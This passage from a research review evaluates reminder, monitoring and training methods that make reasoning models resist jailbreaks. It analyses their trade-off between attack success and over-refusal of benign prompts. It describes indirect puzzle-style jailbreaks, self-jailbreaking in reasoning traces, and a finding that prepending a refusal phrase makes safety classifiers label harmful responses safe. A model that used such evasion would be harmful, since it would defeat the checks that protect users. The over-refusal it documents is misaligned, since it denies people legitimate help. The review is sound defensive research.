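The attack success rate (ASR) is partly biased in SafeThink's favour, because an attack counts as successful if either the trace or the answer contains harmful content. SafeThink deletes steps that a safety model classifies as harmful, so its ASR would fall somewhat even if no answer changed. This bias can't explain the whole difference, since an empty trace contains no harmful steps and still had an ASR of 31.1%. The measure is strict in another way, because an attack counted as successful if any of three responses was harmful.

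MathVista contains little that a safety model should flag, but when Ghosal and colleagues raised the threshold from 0 to 0.3, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 61.4% in R1-Onevision and from 64.7% to 60.5% in LlamaV-o1. They attribute this to unnecessary interventions. These would probably be more common on questions about medicines or locks, where the scorer may rate harmless reasoning as dangerous.

### What the first few steps can and cannot show

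The title of Ghosal and colleagues' paper refers to an experiment on steering depth, in which they allowed SafeThink to act only within the first m steps. In all three model-benchmark pairs they tested, the ASR fell steeply as m rose from 0 (no intervention), reached a low level within three steps, often within two, and changed little after that.

Ghosal and colleagues infer that early steps set the plan and later ones elaborate it. Zhou and colleagues similarly observed that the first sentence after the restatement usually indicates how the trace will proceed. Changing the first steps redirected most of Ghosal and colleagues' traces, which is evidence against the strongest version of the idea that the outcome is settled before thinking.

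But early steering can work even when the decision isn't made early, as with Yang and colleagues' interventions at the first token. The experiment varies only how long the intervention stays available from the start, so it doesn't test an intervention that starts late.

SafeThink's threshold can also explain the flat part of the curve, because the program acts only when a step scores below it. If early steering has already turned the trace towards a refusal, later steps will rarely score that low, so allowing the program to act on them makes little difference. The curve would therefore flatten whether or not a later reminder could have made a harmful trace safe.

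A direct test would switch SafeThink off for the first three steps and on for the rest. If the ASR stayed high, the early steps would have largely determined the outcome. If it fell to the same low level, intervening early would be convenient but not necessary. Each version should insert the same number of reminders to make the comparison fair. Researchers would also need to express position as a share of the trace, since three steps could be a small part of a long trace or half of a short one.

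The safety primer's poor result suggests that placing a reminder early isn't enough by itself. The primer comes before the first step, earlier than SafeThink can act, but the average ASR remained at 31.8%. In one example, a model began with the primer and then immediately explained how to hide a malicious payload in a file. SafeThink may do better because it reacts to text the model has just written, because it discards that text, or because it can repeat the reminder. Inserting "Wait, think safely" once after the first step, without using a safety model or deleting anything, would help separate these explanations.

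### Hidden states, graded scores and rollback

Other triggered methods use different signals and corrections. They include *SafeCompass*, *SFCoT* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) and *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

| Method | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| SafeCompass | Internal signals that the reasoning is becoming dangerous | Steers the reasoning at that moment |
| SFCoT | A low or unstable safety score for a step | Stops the reasoning or rewrites the step |
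| CARE | A safety model flags the text so far | Deletes the latest tokens and inserts a self-criticism |

*SafeCompass* reports up to a tenfold reduction in successful attacks. A monitor that reads hidden states could detect a problem before the model writes it down, which neither SafeThink nor SFCoT can do. But like a probe, it may detect a harmful topic when the model would refuse anyway.

Pan and colleagues combine three scores for each step, all between 0 and 1:

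S = 0.3 S_words + 0.5 S_meaning + 0.2 S_policy

The first score comes from a list of sensitive words, the second from a small model that interprets the sentence, and the third from a check of the step against the rest of the trace. A clearly unsafe step ends the reasoning. For a borderline step, the program generates several paraphrases and scores them too. If the scores vary a lot, it rewrites the step, on the assumption that a safe statement should stay safe when reworded.

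In Qwen3-8B, this lowered the attack success rate from 59.0% to 12.3%, while filtering only the final answer lowered it to 45.1%. The percentages match a set of 195 prompts that Pan and colleagues describe as a sample for quick checks, so successful attacks fell from 115 to 24. There were 36 without the paraphrase check and 27 without rewriting. Rewriting therefore prevented only three more attacks, and the case for it rests more on the quality of the answers, which scored 4.6 on a five-point scale with rewriting and 2.1 when the program cut off borderline steps.

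SFCoT also reduced accuracy on ordinary tasks, from 89.8% to 82.7% on grade-school maths and from 76.9% to 69.8% on general knowledge. Pan and colleagues suggest that some of these questions contain safety risks, but that seems unlikely for many grade-school maths problems. A trigger that checks every step has many chances to raise a false alarm.

CARE was designed for the answers of chat models, and Hu and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes no separate reasoning trace. CARE holds the latest tokens (40 in the main tests) in a buffer before showing them to the user. If the safety model flags the text, CARE empties the buffer. The chat model then writes a criticism of its own response, starting with "oh I'm sorry, I just realized", and continues from there. CARE can repeat this up to five times.

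Hu and colleagues separated the effect of going back from the effect of the inserted text:

| After deleting the flagged tokens | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Sample again, with no added text | 10.1% |
| Insert only the opening phrase | 6.1% |
| Ask for self-criticism, with no set opening | 5.8% |
| Ask for self-criticism with the set opening | 4.5% |

In a preliminary test with no intervention, 12.3% of responses were harmful. Deleting text and trying again therefore achieved little, and most of the improvement came from what the program or the model wrote next. Resampling without a phrase also failed in SafeThink.

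Replacing CARE's opening apology with "wait" left the harmful rate almost unchanged at 4.4%. CARE separately tells the model that its earlier text may have been inappropriate and asks for self-criticism, so the safety content doesn't have to come from the opening phrase. This may be why the replacement worked even though "Wait, think again" failed in SafeThink.

How far back the program goes also matters. With a small buffer, allowing more attempts stopped helping once the harmful rate reached about 4.5%. With larger buffers and a single attempt, the rate fell to about 1%. The text already written seems to lead the model back towards a harmful answer, so removing more of it helps. But a larger buffer also leaves room for a longer self-criticism, and Hu and colleagues did not vary the two separately.

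### Training a model to correct itself

A program that monitors the trace requires extra compute, and an attacker who runs an open-weight model can switch it off. Training the model to write the correction itself, as a spontaneous cue, avoids both problems.

*REFLECTOR* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses indirect jailbreaks, which hide the request in a puzzle that the model solves as it writes. One example marks letters across a series of innocent phrases and asks the model to combine the letters and answer the resulting question. In such attacks, harmful text usually appears only after about 20 tokens, so a check on the opening words can miss it.

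They built training examples by taking a chat model's response to an indirect jailbreak and cutting it at a random step. GPT-5 then wrote a reflection on what was wrong and advice on how to proceed, and the chat model continued to a safe ending. After training on 1,500 such examples and 500 ordinary ones, the model went through reinforcement learning, in which it generates its own responses and learns from their scores. In the best setting, the scores were:

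| | Harmless response | Harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| With a reflection | 1.3 | −0.3 |
| Without a reflection | 1 | 0 |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct originally gave harmless responses to 10.0% of the prompts from one indirect attack, DRA. That share rose to 88.2% after the first stage and 92.3% after the second. Its accuracy on grade-school maths also rose, from 84.5% to 90.2%.

It is less clear that the model learned to correct itself at the right moment. The scores reward a reflection before a harmless response wherever it appears, so a model could score just as well by reflecting at the start of every suspicious request. The response lengths add to this doubt. On direct harmful requests, responses averaged 296 tokens originally, 392 after the first stage and 303 after the second. Ma and colleagues attribute the drop to the model internalising reflection and so needing less text, but reinforcement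 learning may instead have replaced many mid-response corrections with earlier refusals.

In a test of internalisation, preventing the model from writing the special marker that introduces a reflection reduced harmless responses on DRA only from 92.3% to 90.8%. But the model could still write the same reflection in ordinary words, or refuse without one. Removing the reflection's content, and resampling whenever it returned, would be a better test of whether the model relies on the reflection.

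Mao and colleagues chose the point of correction less randomly. Their Chain-of-Guardrail training corrects the steps where self-jailbreaking happens, and the correction depends on how the trace went wrong. In one version, Safety Recomposition, a language model rewrites the reasoning using instructions for that type of failure. The other version, Safety Backtrack, adds a transition phrase that also depends on the type of failure, so that the correction follows naturally from the text before it.

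Different failures call for different corrections. If a trace already includes an acknowledgment of the danger but a disclaimer is treated as sufficient, another question about whether the request is harmful may add nothing. A trace containing an invented innocent purpose needs a sentence that challenges the invention. Mao and colleagues report that their method balances safety and reasoning ability better than existing methods do. They could test how much matching transition phrases to types of failure contributes by training another model on the same traces with the phrases shuffled between types.

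## Whether reminders improve judgement or only increase refusal

A reminder can lower the attack success rate (ASR) without making a model any better at recognising harm, because a model that refuses more of everything also refuses more harmful requests. Suppose researchers test four imaginary models on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts:

| Model | ASR | Over-refusal rate (ORR) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 100% | 0% |
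| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% |
| Refuses 70% of prompts at random | 30% | 70% |
| Judges every prompt correctly | 0% | 0% |

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% but is useless. If a model refuses at the same rate whatever the prompt, its ASR and over-refusal rate (ORR) add up to 100%, so a low ASR means little without the ORR.

It is harder to say whether, for example, a 20-point fall in ASR justifies an 8-point rise in ORR. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, offers one way to compare them. Imagine that the model gives each request a suspicion score and refuses if the score passes a threshold. A reminder could lower the threshold, which increases refusals of both kinds, or it could move the scores of harmful and benign requests further apart, which is better judgement. The measure d′ estimates the distance between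 the two average scores:

d′ = z(share of harmful prompts refused) − z(share of benign prompts refused)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A model that refuses 84% of harmful prompts and 16% of benign ones has a d′ of about 2. A model that refuses at random has a d′ of 0, however often it refuses. The measure assumes that the scores for harmful and benign prompts follow bell curves of equal width, which is an approximation.

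### Three reminder methods on four models

Ri and colleagues retested three methods on the models and difficult prompts from their other experiments. The methods were the safety primer, inserted at the start of every trace; a version of SafeRemind that adds reminders when entropy drops; and progressive self-reflection, which checks the trace every 32 tokens and discards text it flags. Each table cell gives the ASR and then the ORR, in per cent. Each response's refusal score was the share of four classifiers that labelled it a refusal.

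| | No method | Self-reflection | SafeRemind | Safety primer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 / 6.0 | 86.9 / 6.1 | 80.8 / 11.0 | 68.2 / 13.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6 / 21.2 | 38.0 / 43.5 | 32.5 / 44.9 | 30.7 / 49.1 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 / 38.5 | 32.7 / 70.6 | 33.3 / 70.4 | 31.9 / 71.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5 / 44.9 | 29.8 / 42.7 | 21.3 / 49.2 | 22.5 / 48.8 |

No method lowered both the attack success rate (ASR) and the over-refusal rate (ORR) on any model. On Olmo-3-7B-Think, all three roughly halved the ASR and doubled the ORR. Ri and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly gain safety on harmful prompts by losing helpfulness on benign ones.

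The same figures give these values of d′:

| | No method | Self-reflection | SafeRemind | Safety primer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.36 | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Changes smaller than about 0.1 could be due to chance. By this measure, all three methods helped Olmo-3-7B-Think distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones, and the primer also helped Qwen3-8B. GPT-OSS-20B barely changed, and Phi-4-Reasoning lost the little ability it had to distinguish these prompts. Reminders therefore improved judgement in some models rather than only increasing refusal. A reminder that improves judgement but also lowers the threshold for refusal will still raise the ORR, so it fails a test that requires both rates to improve. But Olmo-3-7B-Think went on to refuse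 almost half of the benign prompts, which is a serious drawback.

All the values are low because the harmful prompts are disguised and the benign ones sound dangerous. The values are therefore weak evidence of how well these models handle ordinary requests.

The Phi-4-Reasoning results are odd because three quite different methods produced rates within 1.5 points of each other, all close to those of the imaginary model that refuses 70% of prompts at random. Self-reflection leaves no safety text in the trace, yet it had the same effect as the primer. Hu and colleagues found that resampling achieved little without an added phrase, as did Ghosal and colleagues. Something the three methods share, such as the way the programs start or interrupt the trace, may have caused part of the change. Running the same programs with a neutral sentence in place of the reminder would test this.

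### Whether triggering helps

The retest shows no general advantage for triggered reminders. On Qwen3-8B, the fixed primer lowered the ASR by 18.7 points and raised the ORR by 7.5, while SafeRemind lowered the ASR by only 6.1 points and raised the ORR by 5.0. On Olmo-3-7B-Think, SafeRemind's ASR was slightly higher than the primer's, and its ORR was slightly lower. The two methods gave nearly the same results on the other models.

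However, the version of SafeRemind in the retest differs from the one that Kim and colleagues describe:

| | Kim and colleagues | Ri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Entropy below 0.5 after a line break | Entropy well below its recent average, at any token |
| Reminders per trace | At most one by default | At most three |
| Wording | An order not to respond to requests in 14 harmful categories | A question about whether the request involves potentially harmful content |

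In the retest, the program inserts the reminder when the entropy H falls below a moving threshold:

H < μ − 1.5σ

μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the entropy over a window of ten tokens. Entropy can't be negative, so this can happen only if μ is more than 1.5 times σ. Suppose the entropy is 0.1 at nine tokens and 1.5 at the tenth. Then μ is 0.24, σ is 0.42 and the threshold is −0.39, which no token can fall below. A model that is confident about most tokens and unsure about a few would seldom get a reminder. This may be why SafeRemind did so little for Qwen3-8B, and counting the insertions in each model would check it. The milder wording may also have weakened the method.

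### Why SafeRemind did better in its own tests

Kim and colleagues reported a much larger benefit, with safe answers on JailbreakBench rising from 53% to 90%. The retest used a different version of the method and four models, none of which were among the five that Kim and colleagues tested.

Kim and colleagues also used easier prompts, and a reminder to consider harm is more useful when the harm is easy to see. When Ri and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with no reminder, it complied with 11.9% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and 29.8% of those in JailbreakBench, both of which Kim and colleagues used, but with 85.7% of the WildJailbreak prompts and 91.2% of the FORTRESS prompts in the retest. The benign prompts differ in the same way. GPT-OSS-20B refused 7.9% of the safe requests in XSTest but 58.1% of those in OR-Bench-Hard, the largest source of benign prompts in the retest.

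The judges also measured different things. Kim and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to classify answers as safe or unsafe, while the retest used classifiers that detect refusals. If a model responds to a request for a phishing email with general facts about phishing, Llama Guard 3 may label the answer safe, while the retest would probably count it as compliance.

The original results look more like those of the retest when the same measure is used for harmful and safe prompts. In Kim and colleagues' tests, SafeRemind raised the share of answers containing a refusal phrase from 52% to 82% on JailbreakBench and from 4.4% to 19.2% on the safe requests in XSTest. d′ was therefore almost unchanged, at 1.76 without the reminder and 1.79 with it. Counting phrases is a crude measure, but the result is more consistent with a lower threshold for refusal than with improved judgement.

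### Fewer changes of stance

Ri and colleagues also counted stance oscillations under the three methods. Both the total and the number that significantly changed the outcome fell in nearly every case. The safety primer had these effects:

| | Oscillations per trace | Significant oscillations per trace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 → 0.72 | 0.10 → 0.07 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 → 0.56 | 0.19 → 0.03 |
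| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 → 0.12 | 0.14 → 0.05 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 → 0.17 | 0.09 → 0.05 |

They interpret this as the methods suppressing deliberation that was already scarce. If so, the methods do the opposite of what their developers intended, which was to make models think harder about safety.

A model can weigh a request without reversing its stance. If the primer leads a model to consider harm in its first sentence and settle the matter there, the number of oscillations falls even though the reminder has worked. The share of oscillations that mattered showed a clear fall only in Olmo-3-7B-Think, from about 13% to 5%. In Phi-4-Reasoning, it rose from about 21% to 42%, although the counts are so small that this may mean little. The traces became more uniform, but the results don't show whether the models considered the requests less carefully.

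### Six training methods

One might expect training to improve judgement more than an inserted sentence does, because training can change how the model recognises harm. Ri and colleagues applied six training methods to the same four models. SafeKey trains the key sentence. STAR-1 uses 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety policies, and R1-ACT uses traces that assess harm and refuse early. ThinkSafe trains a model on its own safe traces. STAIR and RAPO also use preferences or rewards, and RAPO rewards safety analysis in proportion to the risk of the request.

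No method lowered both the attack success rate (ASR) and the over-refusal rate (ORR) of any model. ThinkSafe lowered the ASR of Qwen3-8B from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised its ORR from 6.0% to 44.6%. STAR-1 lowered the ORR of GPT-OSS-20B from 44.9% to 14.8% but raised its ASR from 26.5% to 71.7%. R1-ACT raised the ORR of every model and the ASR of three.

As with the reminders, some methods improved judgement but also increased refusals. RAPO lowered the ASR of Olmo-3-7B-Think from 70.6% to 17.7% and raised its ORR from 21.2% to 49.9%, increasing d′ from 0.26 to 0.93. On GPT-OSS-20B, it raised both rates. Ri and colleagues kept most of each method's original settings for every model, so some of the failures may come from settings that didn't suit the model.

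The training methods didn't consistently make stance changes more influential. Models trained on their own traces had fewer stance changes of every kind. Models trained on traces from other sources also had fewer in total, but the number that affected the outcome stayed about the same.

### What the methods' developers could reply

Developers could argue that a model is working properly when it settles on refusing a clearly harmful request at once, because the request needs no deliberation. Ri and colleagues partly agree, noting that some prompts are clear enough to decide immediately. The argument is weaker for the benign prompts, where a quick and settled refusal is a mistake.

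They could also point out that a refusal threshold can be tuned. Kim and colleagues describe SafeRemind as a "tunable safety controller", with more reminders for high-security systems and fewer for general use. They acknowledge that tuning it by hand may slow deployment and suggest future versions could adjust the threshold automatically.

Tuning lets a developer choose how much over-refusal to accept, but the right choice depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose a service using Qwen3-8B receives 10,000 requests as difficult as those in the retest, of which 100 are harmful. The safety primer would prevent about 19 harmful answers and cause about 740 extra refusals of benign requests, or roughly 40 for each harmful answer prevented. If half the requests were harmful, it would prevent about 935 harmful answers and cause 375 extra refusals. A developer might accept 40 extra refusals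 per harmful answer prevented for questions about weapons, but not for questions about locks.

Kim and colleagues also defend some of the extra refusals, arguing that the questions are sensitive or ambiguous. One of their examples is "What kind of drug is crack?". A question about a sensitive topic can still be harmless, and the answer to this one is in any encyclopedia.

### Rewarding harmful reasoning

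A reminder is meant to turn the trace away from harmful content. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* instead has the model explore a harmful interpretation in its trace and then give a safe answer. The idea comes from maths, where a model can follow a wrong line of reasoning and then correct it.

Existing models seldom reason through harmful content and still answer safely. On harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, most traces from the four models the researchers checked stayed largely safe, and the harmful traces usually led to less safe answers. The researchers argue that this contributes to over-refusal, because a model that never works through an ambiguous request can't find out that the request is harmless. These results don't test that argument directly, since all the prompts were harmful.

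They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, SEAR-1.5B, by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's moderation tool scored the harmfulness of the trace and the answer from 0 to 1. On harmful prompts, the rewards were:

- reward for the trace = min(harmfulness of the trace, 0.3)
- reward for the answer = 1 − harmfulness of the answer

Because of the limit, a trace receives no extra reward for a harmfulness score above 0.3. On harmless prompts, the model receives a reward for a helpful answer, which discourages it from refusing everything.

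Training failed when the trace reward and the answer reward were added into one score for the whole response. The answers soon became safe, but training kept making the traces more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. The researchers then left out responses whose answers were already as safe as possible. This made the traces less harmful, because the starting model tended to produce safe traces and safe answers together. Training worked once the researchers applied the trace reward only to the trace tokens and the answer reward only to the answer tokens.

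The researchers compared this version with two others trained on the same data. The overall score combines resistance to jailbreaks with willingness to answer benign prompts. The researchers also replaced the start of the trace with harmful reasoning, and the last two columns show how safe the answers then were for prompts from two sets of harmful requests.

| Reward | Overall score | ClearHarm | FORTRESS |
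|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answer only | 0.892 | 0.869 | 0.769 |
| One score for trace and answer | 0.910 | 0.894 | 0.798 |
| Separate scores (SEAR-1.5B) | 0.930 | 0.901 | 0.815 |

SEAR-1.5B scored higher overall than TARS-7B (0.909), a larger model from earlier work on safety reasoning. When its trace began with harmful reasoning, Qwen3-32B scored only 0.752 on ClearHarm and 0.659 on FORTRESS.

These results suggest that a model can become safer without refusing more, but the overall score is a generous measure. It is the quadratic mean of the defence rate D and the compliance rate C:

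score = √((D² + C²) / 2)

A model that refuses everything has D = 1 and C = 0, so it scores 0.71, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5. The tests with harmful reasoning have a different weakness, because the moderation tool that judged the answers also supplied the training rewards.

It is also uncertain whether the harmful exploration helps the model decide. In one example, the model worked through a guide to blackmail, noted that it was illegal and refused. On harmful prompts, training rewards that sequence whether or not the refusal depends on the exploration. The researchers found that the traces were relevant to their prompts, so they aren't generic harmful text, but this doesn't show that the answers depend on the exploration. Deleting the exploration and resampling the answer, especially on ambiguous benign prompts, would be a better test. The harmful traces are also a risk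 if users can read them. The researchers suggest that the most harmful path may not be the best one to explore.

### Classifiers that mistake refusal phrases for safety

Nearly all these comparisons rely on classifiers to judge the answers. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that such classifiers can mistake a harmful response for a safe one because it contains a refusal phrase. They identified training data as the likely cause. One widely used dataset, WildGuardMix, contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled "unharmful", so a classifier trained on it can learn to treat refusal phrases as a sign of safety.

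To test this, they took harmful responses, added a sentence such as "I cannot fulfill your request" and left everything else unchanged. They tried three refusal phrases and counted how often at least one changed the verdict from harmful to harmless. For comparison, they added the sentence "This topic involves safety considerations" to the start of the same responses. These are the results for 282 harmful responses:

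| Classifier | Refusal phrase at start | Refusal phrase at end | Safety sentence at start |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | 37.7% | 19.6% | 0.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 6.4% | 10.6% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 6.0% | 3.6% | 3.9% |

WildGuard classified only 67.4% of the responses as harmful before the phrases were added, and the phrases made it miss more than half of those. Smaller classifiers were generally easier to mislead. Two classifiers trained on more varied examples of safe responses were much less affected. Feng and colleagues also reduced the problem in seven classifiers by suppressing a small share of their internal components.

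This weakness could make reminder methods look safer than they are. A reminder might lead a model to open with "I can't help with that" and then give the harmful details anyway, and a classifier might call the answer safe. Methods such as CARE, which put an apology in the answer, seem more prone to this error than those that add text only to the trace. The effect on reminder methods is an inference, because Feng and colleagues tested classifiers, not reminder methods. Their safety sentence also changed few verdicts, so a reminder that carries over into the answer should affect the classifier much less if it raises a concern without refusing.

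The bias is probably too small to explain SafeRemind's original results. Suppose 20 of the 100 answers with the reminder were really harmful and all 20 contained a refusal phrase. On another dataset, Feng and colleagues found that such phrases caused the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 to miss at most 24% of harmful answers. At that rate, it would miss about five of the 20, while the number of safe answers rose by 37.

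The retest by Ri and colleagues may be more sensitive to classifier error, because it depends on whether classifiers call an answer a refusal, and two of its four classifiers were WildGuard and a version of Qwen3Guard. In tests by Feng and colleagues, at least one refusal phrase made WildGuard relabel a harmful response as a refusal in 51.5% of cases, compared with 13.5% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. If the same happens with benign answers that open with a caution, the retest would overstate the ORR as well as understate the ASR, and the reminders would seem to increase refusals more than they did. Averaging four classifiers limits the error, and people could measure it by reading a sample of the answers that contain both a refusal phrase and substantial help.
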